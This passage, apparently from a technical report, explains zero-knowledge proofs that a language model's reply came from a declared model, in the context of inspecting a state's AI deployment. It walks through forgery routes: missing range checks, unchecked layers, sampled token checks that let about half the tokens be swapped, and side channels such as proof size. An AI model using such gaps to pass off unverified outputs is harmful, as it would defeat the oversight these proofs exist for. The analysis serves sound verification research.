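Take softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into shares. Suppose a token's query matches three keys with scores of 6, 7 and 6. The model subtracts each score from the highest, which gives 1, 0 and 1, and looks up a rounded value of $8e^{-x}$:

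| Input $x$ | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

It gets 3, 8 and 3, which add up to 14, so the three values receive shares of 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14.

To prove the lookups with LogUp, a method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, the state commits to its three pairs, $(1,3)$, $(0,8)$ and $(1,3)$. It also commits to the number of times it used each row of the table: once for the first row, twice for the second, never for the others. Only then does the inspector choose two random numbers. She uses the first, 10, to merge each pair $(x,y)$ into the single number $x+10y$, so the lookups become 31, 80 and 31. With the second, $Z=81$, she compares two sums of fractions:

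$$\frac{1}{81-31}+\frac{1}{81-80}+\frac{1}{81-31}\;=\;\frac{1}{81-80}+\frac{2}{81-31}\;=\;1.04.$$

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table row in use. If the state had used $(1,4)$ for the last pair, the merged number would be 41 and the left side would equal 1.045. Changing the counts wouldn't have made the two sides equal, because no combination of the table's fractions matches a fraction with $Z-41$ in the denominator, except at a few values of $Z$, and the state had to fix the counts before it knew $Z$. The merging factor has to be random too, because a state that knew it would be 10 could use the pair $(21,1)$, which also merges into 31.

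In a real proof, the fractions are numbers modulo a prime $p$, and a series of sumchecks adds them up in pairs. Sable has one table of $2^{26}$ rows for all its fixed functions and limits, and a sequence of 16,384 tokens requires about 700 billion lookups. If the same false value appeared exactly $p$ times, its fractions would add up to zero modulo $p$ and the check would miss it. Since 700 billion is over 300 times Sable's prime, Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own counts.

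Sable handles the activation function with a larger table. To normalise a vector, the prover adds up the squares of its entries, looks up the reciprocal of the sum's square root, multiplies each entry by that reciprocal, and rounds.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) handles division and square roots without a table of answers. The prover supplies the answer and proves that it is correct. To show that 3 is the whole part of $\sqrt{13}$, it only has to show that 13 lies between $3^2$ and $4^2-1$. Earlier systems needed hundreds or even thousands of relations for such an operation. Because the prover supplies every rounded result in advance, it can also prove different layers in parallel.

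### Arithmetic that wraps around

An integer model rounds all the time, because multiplying small whole numbers and adding up the results gives large ones, which the next step needs in a small format again. Suppose a step divides 13 by 4 and rounds down. The answer is 3 with remainder 1, and the obvious way to prove it is to show that

$$13 = 4c + r, \qquad 0\le r\le 3.$$

In ordinary arithmetic, only $c=3$ works. Modulo 97, $c=27$ with $r=2$ also works, because $4\cdot27+2=110$, which leaves a remainder of 13. The values $c=51$ and $c=76$ work too, so a prover could choose any of the four results and still satisfy the equation.

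To close the gap, the prover also shows that $c$ is at most 23, a step called a range check. Then $4c+r$ is at most 95, which is below 97, so the equation is true in ordinary arithmetic whenever it is true modulo 97. Sable does the range check with one lookup in a table of the permitted numbers.

Every rounding step needs limits like these, and it is easy to miss one. Before Sable's normalisation looks up a square root, it may multiply a small sum of squares by a power of two to bring it between 16,384 and 65,535. A sum of 130,050 is already above that range and should not be multiplied, but $130{,}050\cdot2^{14}$ exceeds Sable's prime by 32,767, so the result modulo the prime falls within the range. The prover could then normalise the vector by the wrong amount. Sable prevents this by checking the sum's range before multiplying. When Solberg removed that check from the prover and verifier,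 a proof forged this way passed.

Solberg tested another forgery on a small model, in the normalisation of queries and keys, and it changed every token of the reply. Sable rejects it only because Solberg divided one inequality by 4 to keep its values below the prime. Larger primes allow larger intermediate results, and zkLLM and zkGPT use primes large enough for any number the model computes. Both systems still need range checks, because when dividing by 4 modulo any odd prime, every remainder a prover could claim has a matching quotient.

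The limits also mean that some inputs may have no proof. If a number leaves its permitted range, Sable's integer model is undefined and an honest prover has to stop. Solberg ran 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately odd sequences through the models without hitting a limit. But someone who knows the weights could search for an input that does, and a state could use this as an excuse for not proving a reply. The inspector can check that excuse by running the integer model, but only if the weights are open.

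### Attention

The softmax example assumed that 7 was the highest score. If the state could claim a maximum of 10, the differences would be 4, 3 and 4, and the exponentials would shrink towards zero or be missing from the table. To prevent this, the Sable prover names the key that produced the maximum and proves that it has that score. A claim below the true maximum, such as 6, would also fail, because the score of 7 would give a difference of $-1$, and the table has no row for negative numbers.

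The scores are products of queries and keys, so sumcheck can prove them without the state committing to them. The state does have to commit to the exponentials, because they come out of a lookup. Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B runs attention 40 times in parallel, in units called heads. With 16,384 tokens, each head computes an exponential for about 134 million pairs of tokens, which adds up to about 340 billion exponentials over 64 layers. That is more than half of the roughly 600 billion committed numbers in the whole record.

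### Choosing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small matrix called a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Sable also supports, uses 8 of 128. The selection needs its own proof because a state that could pick the experts freely might find a combination that makes the declared weights produce the reply it wants. For each token, every layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8 experts.

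Suppose four experts A, B, C and D score 5, 9, 7 and 7, and the router should pick two. Ties go to the expert that comes first, so the right choice is B and C. The Sable prover names C as the cut-off. It then shows that exactly two experts are selected, that each selected expert scores above 7 or scores 7 and comes no later than C, and that every other expert scores below 7 or scores 7 and comes after C.

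The cut-off must also be an actual position in the list. In the matrix example, the row $(8,10)$ has only positions 0 and 1, but its extension also has a value of 16 at "position" 4. A prover that could select such a position could produce almost any score, so it must show that every bit of the position is 0 or 1.

The next step is to prove the product with the chosen expert's weights. One sumcheck reduces it to a claim about a single value of that expert's matrix. A second sumcheck runs over all 128 experts, multiplying the chosen one by 1 and the others by 0, and reduces that claim to one about the whole stack of matrices, which the state can prove by opening its commitment. Solberg checked that Sable rejects a proof in which a token goes to an expert the router did not select.

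### Linking the layers

The 9 left over from the matrix example was a claim about the vectors that went into the multiplication. An earlier step produced those vectors, so the 9 is now the claim to be proved, as the 100 was before. The prover runs the protocol for that earlier step, which produces new claims about the step's inputs and weights. Sable repeats this backward through the whole model, starting with the scores that determined the reply and ending at the first layer. Where two later steps used the same vector, Sable merges their claims into one with another sumcheck.

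At the start of the model, a table of weights turns each token into its first vector. The inspector knows the tokens, so the last claim becomes one about known rows of this table, which the inspector can check against the commitment. The prover also collects all the claims about weights, like the 16, and opens the commitment for them together at the end.

The state has to commit to its record before it learns any challenge, but the full record of a long sequence would not fit in memory. The Sable prover therefore goes through the model twice. It first runs forward, computing each layer and committing to the results, but keeps only the vectors that pass between layers. It then works back from the last layer to the first, computing each layer again and proving it.

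In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), each layer has its own proofs and commitments to the vectors that enter and leave it. The inspector checks each proof and confirms that the vectors leaving one layer have the same commitment as those entering the next. Because the proofs are separate, several computers can prove the layers at the same time. Each proof also includes a Merkle path that ties the layer's weights to one published root for the model.

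Because each layer has its own proof, the inspector can save effort by checking only some layers, and Wang offers a method for picking those with the greatest effect on the output. As Wang says, this gives up full soundness. If the inspector skips even one layer, the state can claim that any vectors came out of it and feed them to the next. It could calculate which vectors would make the remaining layers produce the reply it wants, and every proof she checks would still be valid.

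### Hiding the messages

So far the inspector has seen the polynomial $40+18X+2X^2$. The 40 is $5\cdot8$, so if she knew the 5, she could work out the 8, which is a combination of two secret weights. She could collect many such combinations over thousands of proofs, and hiding the opened values of the commitment would not stop this leak.

Benno and colleagues have the prover send Pedersen commitments to the coefficients instead of the coefficients. The test $g(0)+g(1)=100$ is the same as $2\cdot40+18+2=100$. Pedersen commitments can be added, so the inspector can run this test without seeing the coefficients. Other tests, such as $9\cdot16=144$, multiply two hidden values. For these, the prover combines its real record of the inspector's checks with a randomly generated record that also passes. The inspector examines only the combination, in which the random numbers hide the real ones. The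 real record covers only the inspector's checks, so it is much smaller than the record of the model's computation.

Sable sends its polynomials in the open. Solberg lists masked sumcheck messages among the parts that a version for secret weights would still need.

### From scores to a reply

The last step is the choice of each token. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so Sable compares the chosen token's score with every other score in the vocabulary. Each position has 152,064 scores, and ties go to the token with the lowest number.

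Proving that a token was sampled correctly takes more work. Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, 7 and 6. The exponential table gives them weights of 3, 8 and 3, as before. These add up to 14, so the first token gets the numbers 0 to 2, the second gets 3 to 10 and the third gets 11 to 13. The seed supplies a random fraction, say 0.7, and $0.7\cdot14$ rounds down to 9, so the model has to choose the second token. The prover shows that the weights and their sum are right and that 9 falls in the chosen token's interval. A state that picked another token would have to prove a false inequality, because 9 is outside that token's interval.

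The stopping rule is easier to check because the tokens are public. The inspector only has to check that no stop token appears too early and that the reply either ends with one or reaches the length limit.

### What each system proves

Systems that use similar methods differ considerably in what an accepted proof covers. zkLLM (2024) has its own lookup argument and a dedicated protocol for attention. Solberg says it handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, while Gailly and colleagues say it covers only parts of inference, such as softmax. Both descriptions come from developers of later systems, who may use different standards for what counts as proving inference. Qu and colleagues present zkGPT as a way to prove inference for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but Gailly and colleagues call the system a partial implementation for a single token.

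DeepProve covers every generated token for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, a more recent Google model family. Wang measured complete layers in NanoZK only up to a vector length of 128, so the times for a full layer at GPT-2's vector length of 768 are projections. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build a library of separately proved operations that they can reassemble for different architectures, which should help a state whose eight models differ in design.

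FlashProve handles by far the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve uses an integer model with lookup tables, similar to Sable's, but works only with mixture-of-experts models and contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae.

| System | Tested on | What a proof covers | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|
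| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Inference or parts of it (accounts differ) | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One token, according to Gailly and colleagues | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | All generated tokens | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | Small GPT-2-style layers | Each layer, linked to the next | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen models of 30 to 32 billion parameters | Whole reply, with sampling and stopping rule | No |
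| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | One greedy token by default | Yes |

The last two rows matter most to the inspector. By default, a FlashProve proof shows which token the model would choose next after a given window of text. Ticong confirms in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark worked this way. If the inspector has a 200-token reply and gets a proof for the last token, she learns that a declared model would have chosen that token given the prompt and the first 199 tokens, but the ninth model could have written those 199.

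FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply. This needn't take much longer, because the model's pass over the text already produces scores at every position, and Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed. The rule for each token is looser than greedy choice, and how much this matters depends on how many other tokens it accepts. If another model's token passed 99% of the time, a 100-token reply from that model would pass more than a third of the time. Solberg notes that FlashProve also has no stopping rule, so a reply that the server cut short passes as a shorter reply.

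Sable's statement is much closer to the inference condition the inspector needs. It fixes every token, the random draws and the end of the reply, so a declared model can produce only one reply for a given prompt, seed and decoding settings. But Sable leaks the weights, so it can't be used for the secret models in a state's declaration.

FlashProve-Next is meant to hide the weights and cover whole replies generated with sampling, but Song saves work by checking only a random sample of the computation and the tokens. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this gap because providers usually cheat to save money, but a state might let its secret model choose nearly half the words. The inspector could demand that the threshold be lowered from half the tokens to a tenth. The prover would then have to check 2,073 samples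 instead of 315, and Song estimates that each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

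## Proving that the commitment is in the declared set

If the state is willing to reveal that model 5 produced the reply, membership is easy to check. The inspector finds $C_5$ in her copy of the list, or verifies its Merkle path to $R$, and then checks the inference proof against $C_5$. The bank's auditor worked this way, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an insurance company and its customers.

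Existing proof systems suit this arrangement because the commitment is part of their public statement. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, formally defines a checking algorithm that takes the commitment as an input. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running. Such a proof appears feasible with current methods.

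### What a hidden entry would protect

The commitment hides the weights even when the inspector knows which entry she is looking at. But knowing the entry lets her sort replies by model. Over a few thousand proofs, she could find out that model 5 serves both the tax office and the foreign ministry, how much of the work it does, and on which day the ministry switched to model 7. If she found a prompt that makes the tax office's chatbot misbehave, she would know it might work on the ministry's internal assistant too.

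Hiding the entry protects this information only partly. If eight models are used equally, she can guess right one time in eight. If model 5 writes 90% of all replies, she can guess right nine times out of ten without looking at a proof. If two services decode greedily, she can ask both the same questions and check whether the answers match, which no membership proof can prevent. Hiding the entry is therefore worth doing mainly for services she can't query herself, such as the ministry's assistant.

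It also means that if model 3 turns out to be dangerous, she can't tell which past replies came from it unless the state later reveals the entries. A treaty that allowed two of the eight models only in research would need a separate list for each permitted use, which would leave fewer models that a reply could have come from.

### Ways to hide the entry

The most direct way is to check the Merkle path inside the zero-knowledge proof. At each level, the prover has the hash so far, $h$, the neighbouring hash, $v$, and a secret bit $b$ that puts them in order:

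$$\text{left} = h + b(v-h), \qquad \text{right} = v + b(h-v).$$

For $C_5$ the bits are 1, 0 and 1 from the bottom up, so its hash goes on the right, then the left, then the right. The prover also has to show that each bit $b$ is 0 or 1, by proving that $b(1-b)=0$, since any other value of $b$ would put a mixture of the two hashes in each place. The inspector sees only $R$. For 1,000 models, the proof covers ten hashes for the path and one for the commitment. These eleven hashes add about 31 microseconds of proving time at Solberg's BLAKE3 rate.

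*Verifiable Member and Order Queries on a List in Zero-Knowledge* (Ghosh, Ohrimenko and Tamassia, 2014) points out that when an ordinary Merkle path is shown in the open, its length reveals roughly how many entries there are, and in a sorted tree the path also reveals an entry's rank. If the path is kept inside a proof, only the depth of the tree remains visible. The state could hide the true number of models by filling a deeper tree with dummy entries. The inspector would probably object, because a dummy commitment looks exactly like a commitment to an undeclared model.

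Elliptic-curve commitments can instead use the one-out-of-many proof, which Jens Groth and Markulf Kohlweiss published in 2015. The state adds a random multiple of the public point $H$ to the Pedersen commitment $C_5$ to get $C' = C_5 + tH$. This new commitment is to the same weights but looks unrelated to every entry on the list. The state then has to show, without revealing $i$, that some difference $D_i = C' - C_i$ is a multiple of $H$ alone, which means the weights have cancelled out.

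With only two entries, and the right one in position 1, the proof works as follows:

1. The state picks secret random numbers $a$ and $b$ and sends $A = a(D_1 - D_0) + bH$. It also commits to its position, 1, and to $a$.
2. The inspector sends a random challenge $x$.
3. The state replies with $f = x + a$. Since $a$ is random, $f$ doesn't reveal the position.
4. The inspector computes $fD_1 + (x-f)D_0 - A$, which comes to $xD_1 - bH$. As $D_1 = tH$, this is $(xt-b)H$, and the state completes the proof by sending the number $xt-b$.

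If neither difference were a multiple of $H$ alone, the state would almost certainly have no number to send in step 4. The state must also prove that its committed position is 0 or 1. Otherwise it could use a position of one half and pass off the average of two declared models as a member of the list. For longer lists, the state commits to each bit of the position separately. A list of 1,000 models needs ten bits, but the inspector must still include all 1,000 commitments in her calculation.

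A large model has many commitments, one for each row of its weight table. The state would give every row fresh randomness, and the inspector would combine the rows with random multipliers before running the proof. For eight models of 400 billion parameters, this takes about five million point multiplications, and the new commitment $C'$ is again about 20 megabytes. Every row needs its own randomness because an auditor could otherwise confirm a guess about a single row, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, warns.

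An accumulator compresses the whole list into one number. Suppose the primes 3, 5 and 7 stand for three models. With base 2 and arithmetic modulo 77, the accumulator is $2^{3\cdot5\cdot7} \equiv 43$. To show that 5 is included, the state computes $2^{3\cdot7} \equiv 57$, and the inspector checks that $57^5 \equiv 43$. The state can hide which entry it is using by proving in zero knowledge that it knows a prime and a matching number that pass this check.

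A real modulus has hundreds of digits. Anyone who knows its factors can produce a matching number for models that are not on the list, so two states that distrust each other would have to generate the modulus jointly without either learning the factors. Ghosh and colleagues use accumulators based on elliptic curves instead, but their efficient scheme assumes that whoever creates the list is honest. For a few hundred or thousand models, accumulators seem to offer little advantage over a path of ten hashes.

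Zero-knowledge sets, which Silvio Micali and colleagues introduced in 2003, can also prove that an entry is absent from a list. They use a tree with a place for every possible entry, and almost all the places are empty. In *Proofs of Zero Knowledge*, Bauer (2018) explains a version of this tree without the privacy. The hash of an entry's name fixes its place in the tree, so a path that ends in an empty place proves the entry is absent. All empty subtrees of the same height have the same known hash, so nobody has to store them. Zero-knowledge sets replace the plain hashes with special commitments, which let the prover fill in empty branches only when someone asks about them. An answer then reveals nothing else about the list, not even its size.

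These sets hide every entry except the one the inspector asks about, because she has to name it to learn whether it is on the list. To hide that entry too, which her case requires, the state would have to check the answer inside another zero-knowledge proof, as with the Merkle path.

They are practical for shorter data, though. *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) uses them to let software customers ask whether a product contains a vulnerable component without seeing the full inventory. On more than 43,000 real inventories, committing, proving and checking each took well under a second. The supplier signs each commitment and publishes it in a public log that nobody can rewrite, so all customers see the same inventory. A state's declaration needs something similar, because otherwise the state could give two inspectors different roots.

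The methods also differ in how the list changes when the state adds or withdraws a model.

| Method | Adding a model | Withdrawing a model | Can prove absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle path inside the proof | Fill an empty place and publish a new root | Empty the place and publish a new root | Only if the name fixes the place |
| One-out-of-many proof | Append a commitment to the list | Delete the commitment | No |
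| Accumulator | Raise the accumulator and each model's matching number to the new prime | Recompute from the remaining primes | Yes, with a different matching number |
| Zero-knowledge set | Publish a new commitment | Publish a new commitment | Yes |

With a Merkle tree, an inspector who keeps only the roots can check that a change affected a single entry. The state gives her the neighbouring hashes along one path. These hashes must produce the old root when combined with the old entry, and the new root when combined with the new entry.

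Changes to the list can reveal the hidden model. Heiss, Muth and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Disclosing Credential On-chaining for Blockchain-based Decentralized Applications*, note that someone who repeatedly proves that a secret number lies within different ranges may reveal it, because it must lie where all the ranges overlap. The same is true of lists of models. Suppose an agency keeps the same model while the state withdraws models 0 to 3 and adds two others. Proofs from before and after the change show that the agency's model is 4, 5, 6 or 7. If the state then withdraws 4 and 6 and the agency proves membership again with the same model, only 5 and 7 remain possible.

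### Joining membership to inference

The membership proof and the inference proof must concern the same model. With elliptic-curve commitments, both proofs use $C'$ to ensure this. The one-out-of-many proof shows that $C'$ contains the weights of a listed model, and the inference proof opens $C'$ directly, so the inspector never learns which entry $C'$ came from. However, these commitments require slow arithmetic.

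Hash-based commitments can't be re-randomised in this way. If the state adds new random numbers to the weight table, encodes it and hashes the result, it gets a root with no usable relation to the old one. It could commit to the weights again inside each proof, but proving the hashes of a whole model takes too long, as it does with an ordinary hash of the file.

The general solution is recursion, in which the state proves that it holds another proof. It first makes an ordinary inference proof $\pi$ for $C_5$ and keeps it secret. It then proves to the inspector that it knows $C$, $i$, $p$ and $\pi$ such that

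$$\mathrm{Root}(C,i,p)=R \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(C,x,y,s,\pi)=\text{accept}.$$

Both conditions use the same $C$, so they concern the same model. The inspector sees only the outer proof, which is why Solberg plans to use one to fix Sable's leak.

The outer proof must cover every step the inspector's computer would have performed to check $\pi$. Checking a 4,096-token Sable proof takes 4.2 million BLAKE3 steps, about 2.5 million for Merkle trees and 1.7 million for computing the challenges. Proving these steps would take an estimated 12 seconds, or about 5.5 seconds at the faster rate of 1.3 microseconds per step that Solberg measured on larger batches. The eleven extra hashes for membership add no noticeable time.

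Those 12 seconds cover only the hashing. The verifier also performs 11 million multiplications in Sable's larger number system. Solberg has not yet built a circuit for them, or the further layers that would make the proof short and zero-knowledge. Solberg's performance model puts the first recursive layer at about a tenth of the main proof. This may be optimistic, because the estimate assumed 4,096 table cells per BLAKE3 step and the finished circuit uses 5,344. The same model predicted 38 seconds for the main proof, which took 92.5.

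Solberg's planned recursion leaves the top hashes of the weight trees and the model's constants visible so that the inspector can compare them with the published digests. This suits an open model, but here it would reveal which entry the state used. The state would have to move these values inside the outer proof and prove their hashes too. Each entry on the list would have to cover the model's constants as well as its weights.

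Recursion also raises a theoretical problem. The security analysis of the inner proof relies on the random oracle model, but the outer proof must contain the hash function's actual code, so the analysis no longer strictly applies. Cryptographers generally accept this risk as reasonable. Song's FlashProve-Next avoids it by linking the turns of a conversation without checking one proof inside another.

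Song's design also suggests a shorter route to a combined proof. A FlashProve-Next proof already checks the opened weights against their commitment internally, then hashes that commitment with other hidden values to get the model's public identifier. A version for the state could keep the identifier secret and continue hashing up the Merkle path to $R$. This would take about ten more hashes and no recursion, provided the inspector had checked the setup proof for every model when the state declared it. But the identifier also covers the hidden system prompt, so the state would have to update the list whenever it changed that prompt. It could avoid this by listing only the weight commitments and committing to the prompts separately.

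If the state is willing to reveal that a group of replies came from the same model, it could prove membership once for the whole group. It would make a fresh commitment to model 5 for the foreign ministry and prove in zero knowledge that this commitment matches some entry on the list. To do this, it could open both commitments at the same random point, with the listed one opened inside the proof. All the ministry's inference proofs could then use the new commitment openly. FlashProve's setup takes about 39 minutes, so making a fresh commitment would be acceptable once a month but not for every reply.

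These designs remain proposals. A literature search found no system that proves membership and inference together for a language model. FlashProve-Next comes closest, but its model identifier is public. Wang's NanoZK includes Merkle paths in its proofs, but they lead to the root of a single model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors in September 2026 and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product, even without proof of membership.

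### What can give the entry away

A proof can hide the commitment and still reveal the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes the usual setting, in which the architecture is part of the public statement. If the eight declared models have different architectures, the statement alone identifies the one that wrote the reply. Most proof systems also use a circuit optimised for the particular model, as *zkComposer* notes, so proofs for different models differ in size and proving time.

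Sable's measurements for sequences of 4,096 tokens show how large these differences can be:

| Model | Proof size | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 134.8 MiB | 92.5 s | 18.8 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 165.1 MiB | 121.8 s | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 106.2 MiB | 84.7 s | 20.2 s |

The first two models have the same number of layers and the same vector length, but an inspector could tell them apart by the size of the file. The inspector could do so just as well from the proving time, which varied by only 0.03 seconds across three runs for Qwen2.5-32B.

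Constant-size proofs would remove one of these clues. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims constant proof size and checking time for models as large as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. But its verifier uses the model's public commitment, and a constant size doesn't hide how long the proof took to make. The state could hide the proving time by releasing all proofs at a fixed time, such as the next morning.

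The reply can identify the model too. Sable's statement refers to numbered tokens rather than text, and the numbering depends on the model's vocabulary. If model 5 is the only one that splits words in a certain way, the token numbers can identify it. To prevent this, the state would have to publish the reply as plain text and prove the conversion into tokens in zero knowledge.

### One circuit for all the models

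The state could hide the architecture by using one circuit large enough for any model on its list. For smaller models, it would fill the unused layers and matrix entries with zeros and include the actual dimensions in the hidden data. Every proof would then take at least as long as one for the most demanding model.

In a common circuit for two of Sable's models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, a proof for the first would take at least as long as a proof for the second does now. That is 44% longer than its current time at 4,096 tokens, and 2.5 times as long at 16,384 tokens (669 seconds instead of 266). The real times would be higher because the common circuit would also need the steps for choosing experts, which Qwen3-32B doesn't use. The penalty is largest for small models. If proving time grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, a model with one billion parameters would take about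 30 times as long to prove in a circuit built for 32 billion.

The state could reduce the penalty by sorting its models into size classes with one circuit each, but then a model is hidden only among others in its class. Song does something similar with public profiles, which set upper limits on a model's dimensions, and models that share a profile would look alike.

Recursion could avoid much of this work. Each model would keep its own efficient inner circuit. A first outer layer, built for that model's architecture, would turn the inner proof into one of a standard size and format, and a second outer layer, identical for all eight models, would check the standard proof. Each model's entry on the list would include the digest of its architecture's checking program, so the second layer could confirm that the state used the right program without revealing which one. The inspector would have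 to examine all eight programs when the state declared its models. She would learn which architectures are on the list, but not which one produced the reply.

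## The difference between the model proved and the model served

If the ministry's chatbot runs in floating point, as most language models do, a proof made with Sable or FlashProve would cover only an integer version of the model, which sometimes outputs different tokens. An honest state may therefore be unable to prove that a reply came from one of its declared models, even when it did.

### Why floating-point results vary

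A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer may have to round after every addition. Suppose the computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A single entry of a matrix product in Qwen2.5-32B can be a sum of 5,120 products, and a GPU splits such sums among many small units. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces what determines the order of the additions. The number of requests in a batch changes the shape of the matrices, which may lead the software to pick a routine that divides the sums differently. The order also depends on the chip, since the matrix units of Nvidia's A100 add eight products at a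 time to a running total, while other generations group them differently. Each generation also has its own built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials.

These differences usually don't affect the reply, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can swap them. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may be very different.

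Cankaya found almost no true randomness in models' numerical results. When the chip type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their content never did. Identical runs differed only when they used a routine for certain compressed models, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the exact results of several Nvidia GPUs, and tested it on a complete pass through a four-billion-parameter model.

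Floating-point inference would therefore be a fixed function if $F$ included all these conditions and the state recorded the batch size at every step. That would help someone rerunning the model, but it would be hard to prove. Sumcheck handles matrix products efficiently because their entries are exact sums. Sable's integer version rounds only once, at the end of the sum. An A100 cuts off digits after every eight products, so a sum of 5,120 products would involve 640 roundings, each with its own range check.

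### How closely the integer version follows the original

Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Solberg ran both versions on the same 145 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 297,000 positions in total. The two versions ranked the same token highest at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was 8.3% higher.

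The integer version isn't wrong at the other 13.7% of positions. The original ranked the actual next word first 62.0% of the time, and the integer version did so 60.4% of the time. Often several words would fit, and the two versions simply prefer different ones. The gap is also small on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

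| Model | Same top token | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

Sable's integer version changes the model noticeably more than ordinary compression does. Two common eight-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions, and their perplexity rose by only 0.7% and 1.6%.

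Some of this loss looks avoidable. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap to the queries and keys in attention, which have only eight bits each. Giving them twelve bits each would remove 37% of the gap but would increase proving time by an estimated 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the existing precision better between queries and keys removed 23% of the gap for the dense model and 53% for the mixture of experts, with no extra proving time.

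Two versions of a model can get similar test scores but behave differently. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit original. An auditor who has tested only the original for dangerous behaviour can't assume that the results apply exactly to the integer version. She should test the integer version if that is the one the state is going to serve.

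For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the integer version's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text from WikiText-2. These figures aren't directly comparable with Sable's, because the models differ and FlashProve starts from weights that somebody else had already compressed to four bits. FlashProve has no results on task benchmarks such as MMLU.

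Even a 6.8% mismatch rate per token is high when a proof requires every token to match. If we treat the positions as independent, a ten-token reply matches in full with probability $0.932^{10}$, or about half the time, and a 100-token reply about one time in 1,100. Real replies may match somewhat more often, since a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to text from another source. But in the one direct test, according to Ticong, FlashProve's developers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none of them matched the integer model's top token at every position.

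A state therefore usually can't give an exact proof of a reply served in floating point, so a missing proof is hardly evidence of a ninth model. A missing proof can also leak information about hidden values, as Song points out. To avoid this, the state can serve the integer version or use a proof that allows for rounding errors.

### Serving the integer version

If the chatbot runs the integer version from the start, the model served and the model proved are the same. The reply doesn't depend on the batch or the chip, and an honest state can prove any reply except in the rare case where a number leaves its permitted range. A missing proof would then be good reason for suspicion.

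Besides the loss of accuracy, the state has to accept slower service when the model handles many requests at once. Solberg wrote a serving program for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with SGLang, a widely used program, running the model in eight-bit floating point on the same GPU. Each request had a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512. With one request at a time, the integer version was slightly faster, at 27.5 tokens per second against 25.3. With 32 requests at once, it generated 428.5 tokens per second against 542, and it took 38.8 seconds to process the prompts instead of 14.6.

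Counting both reading and writing, the integer version processed 212.9 tokens per second and the eight-bit version 365.7. The state would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs to run this workload with the integer version. Part of the difference arises because Solberg has not tuned the integer version's software as thoroughly. For example, it reads prompts only two at a time. The difference may therefore shrink.

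The slowdown affects all traffic, including replies that nobody challenges. A state might have to prove only a few thousand replies a year, but it can't know which ones the inspector will pick, so it would have to serve every reply in integer form.

Developers have also made floating-point serving more predictable, with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for routines from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, while the developers of DeepSeek-V4 claim minimal overhead for theirs. Such routines help anyone who wants to repeat a computation, but they don't make the integer proof work, because a floating-point model that always gives the same reply can still reply differently from its integer version.

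### Allowing for rounding errors

The alternative is to leave the service unchanged and relax what the proof requires. FlashProve's optional rule for whole replies does this by accepting some tokens that aren't the integer model's first choice.

Song's FlashProve-Next instead allows for rounding inside the computation. While the model runs in floating point, the provider records the inputs and outputs of each block, such as a matrix product. The provider then commits to this record, and the proof checks a random selection of blocks. For each one, it recomputes the result from the recorded inputs, calculates the largest error that rounding could have caused, and accepts the recorded output if it differs from the recomputed result by no more than that amount.

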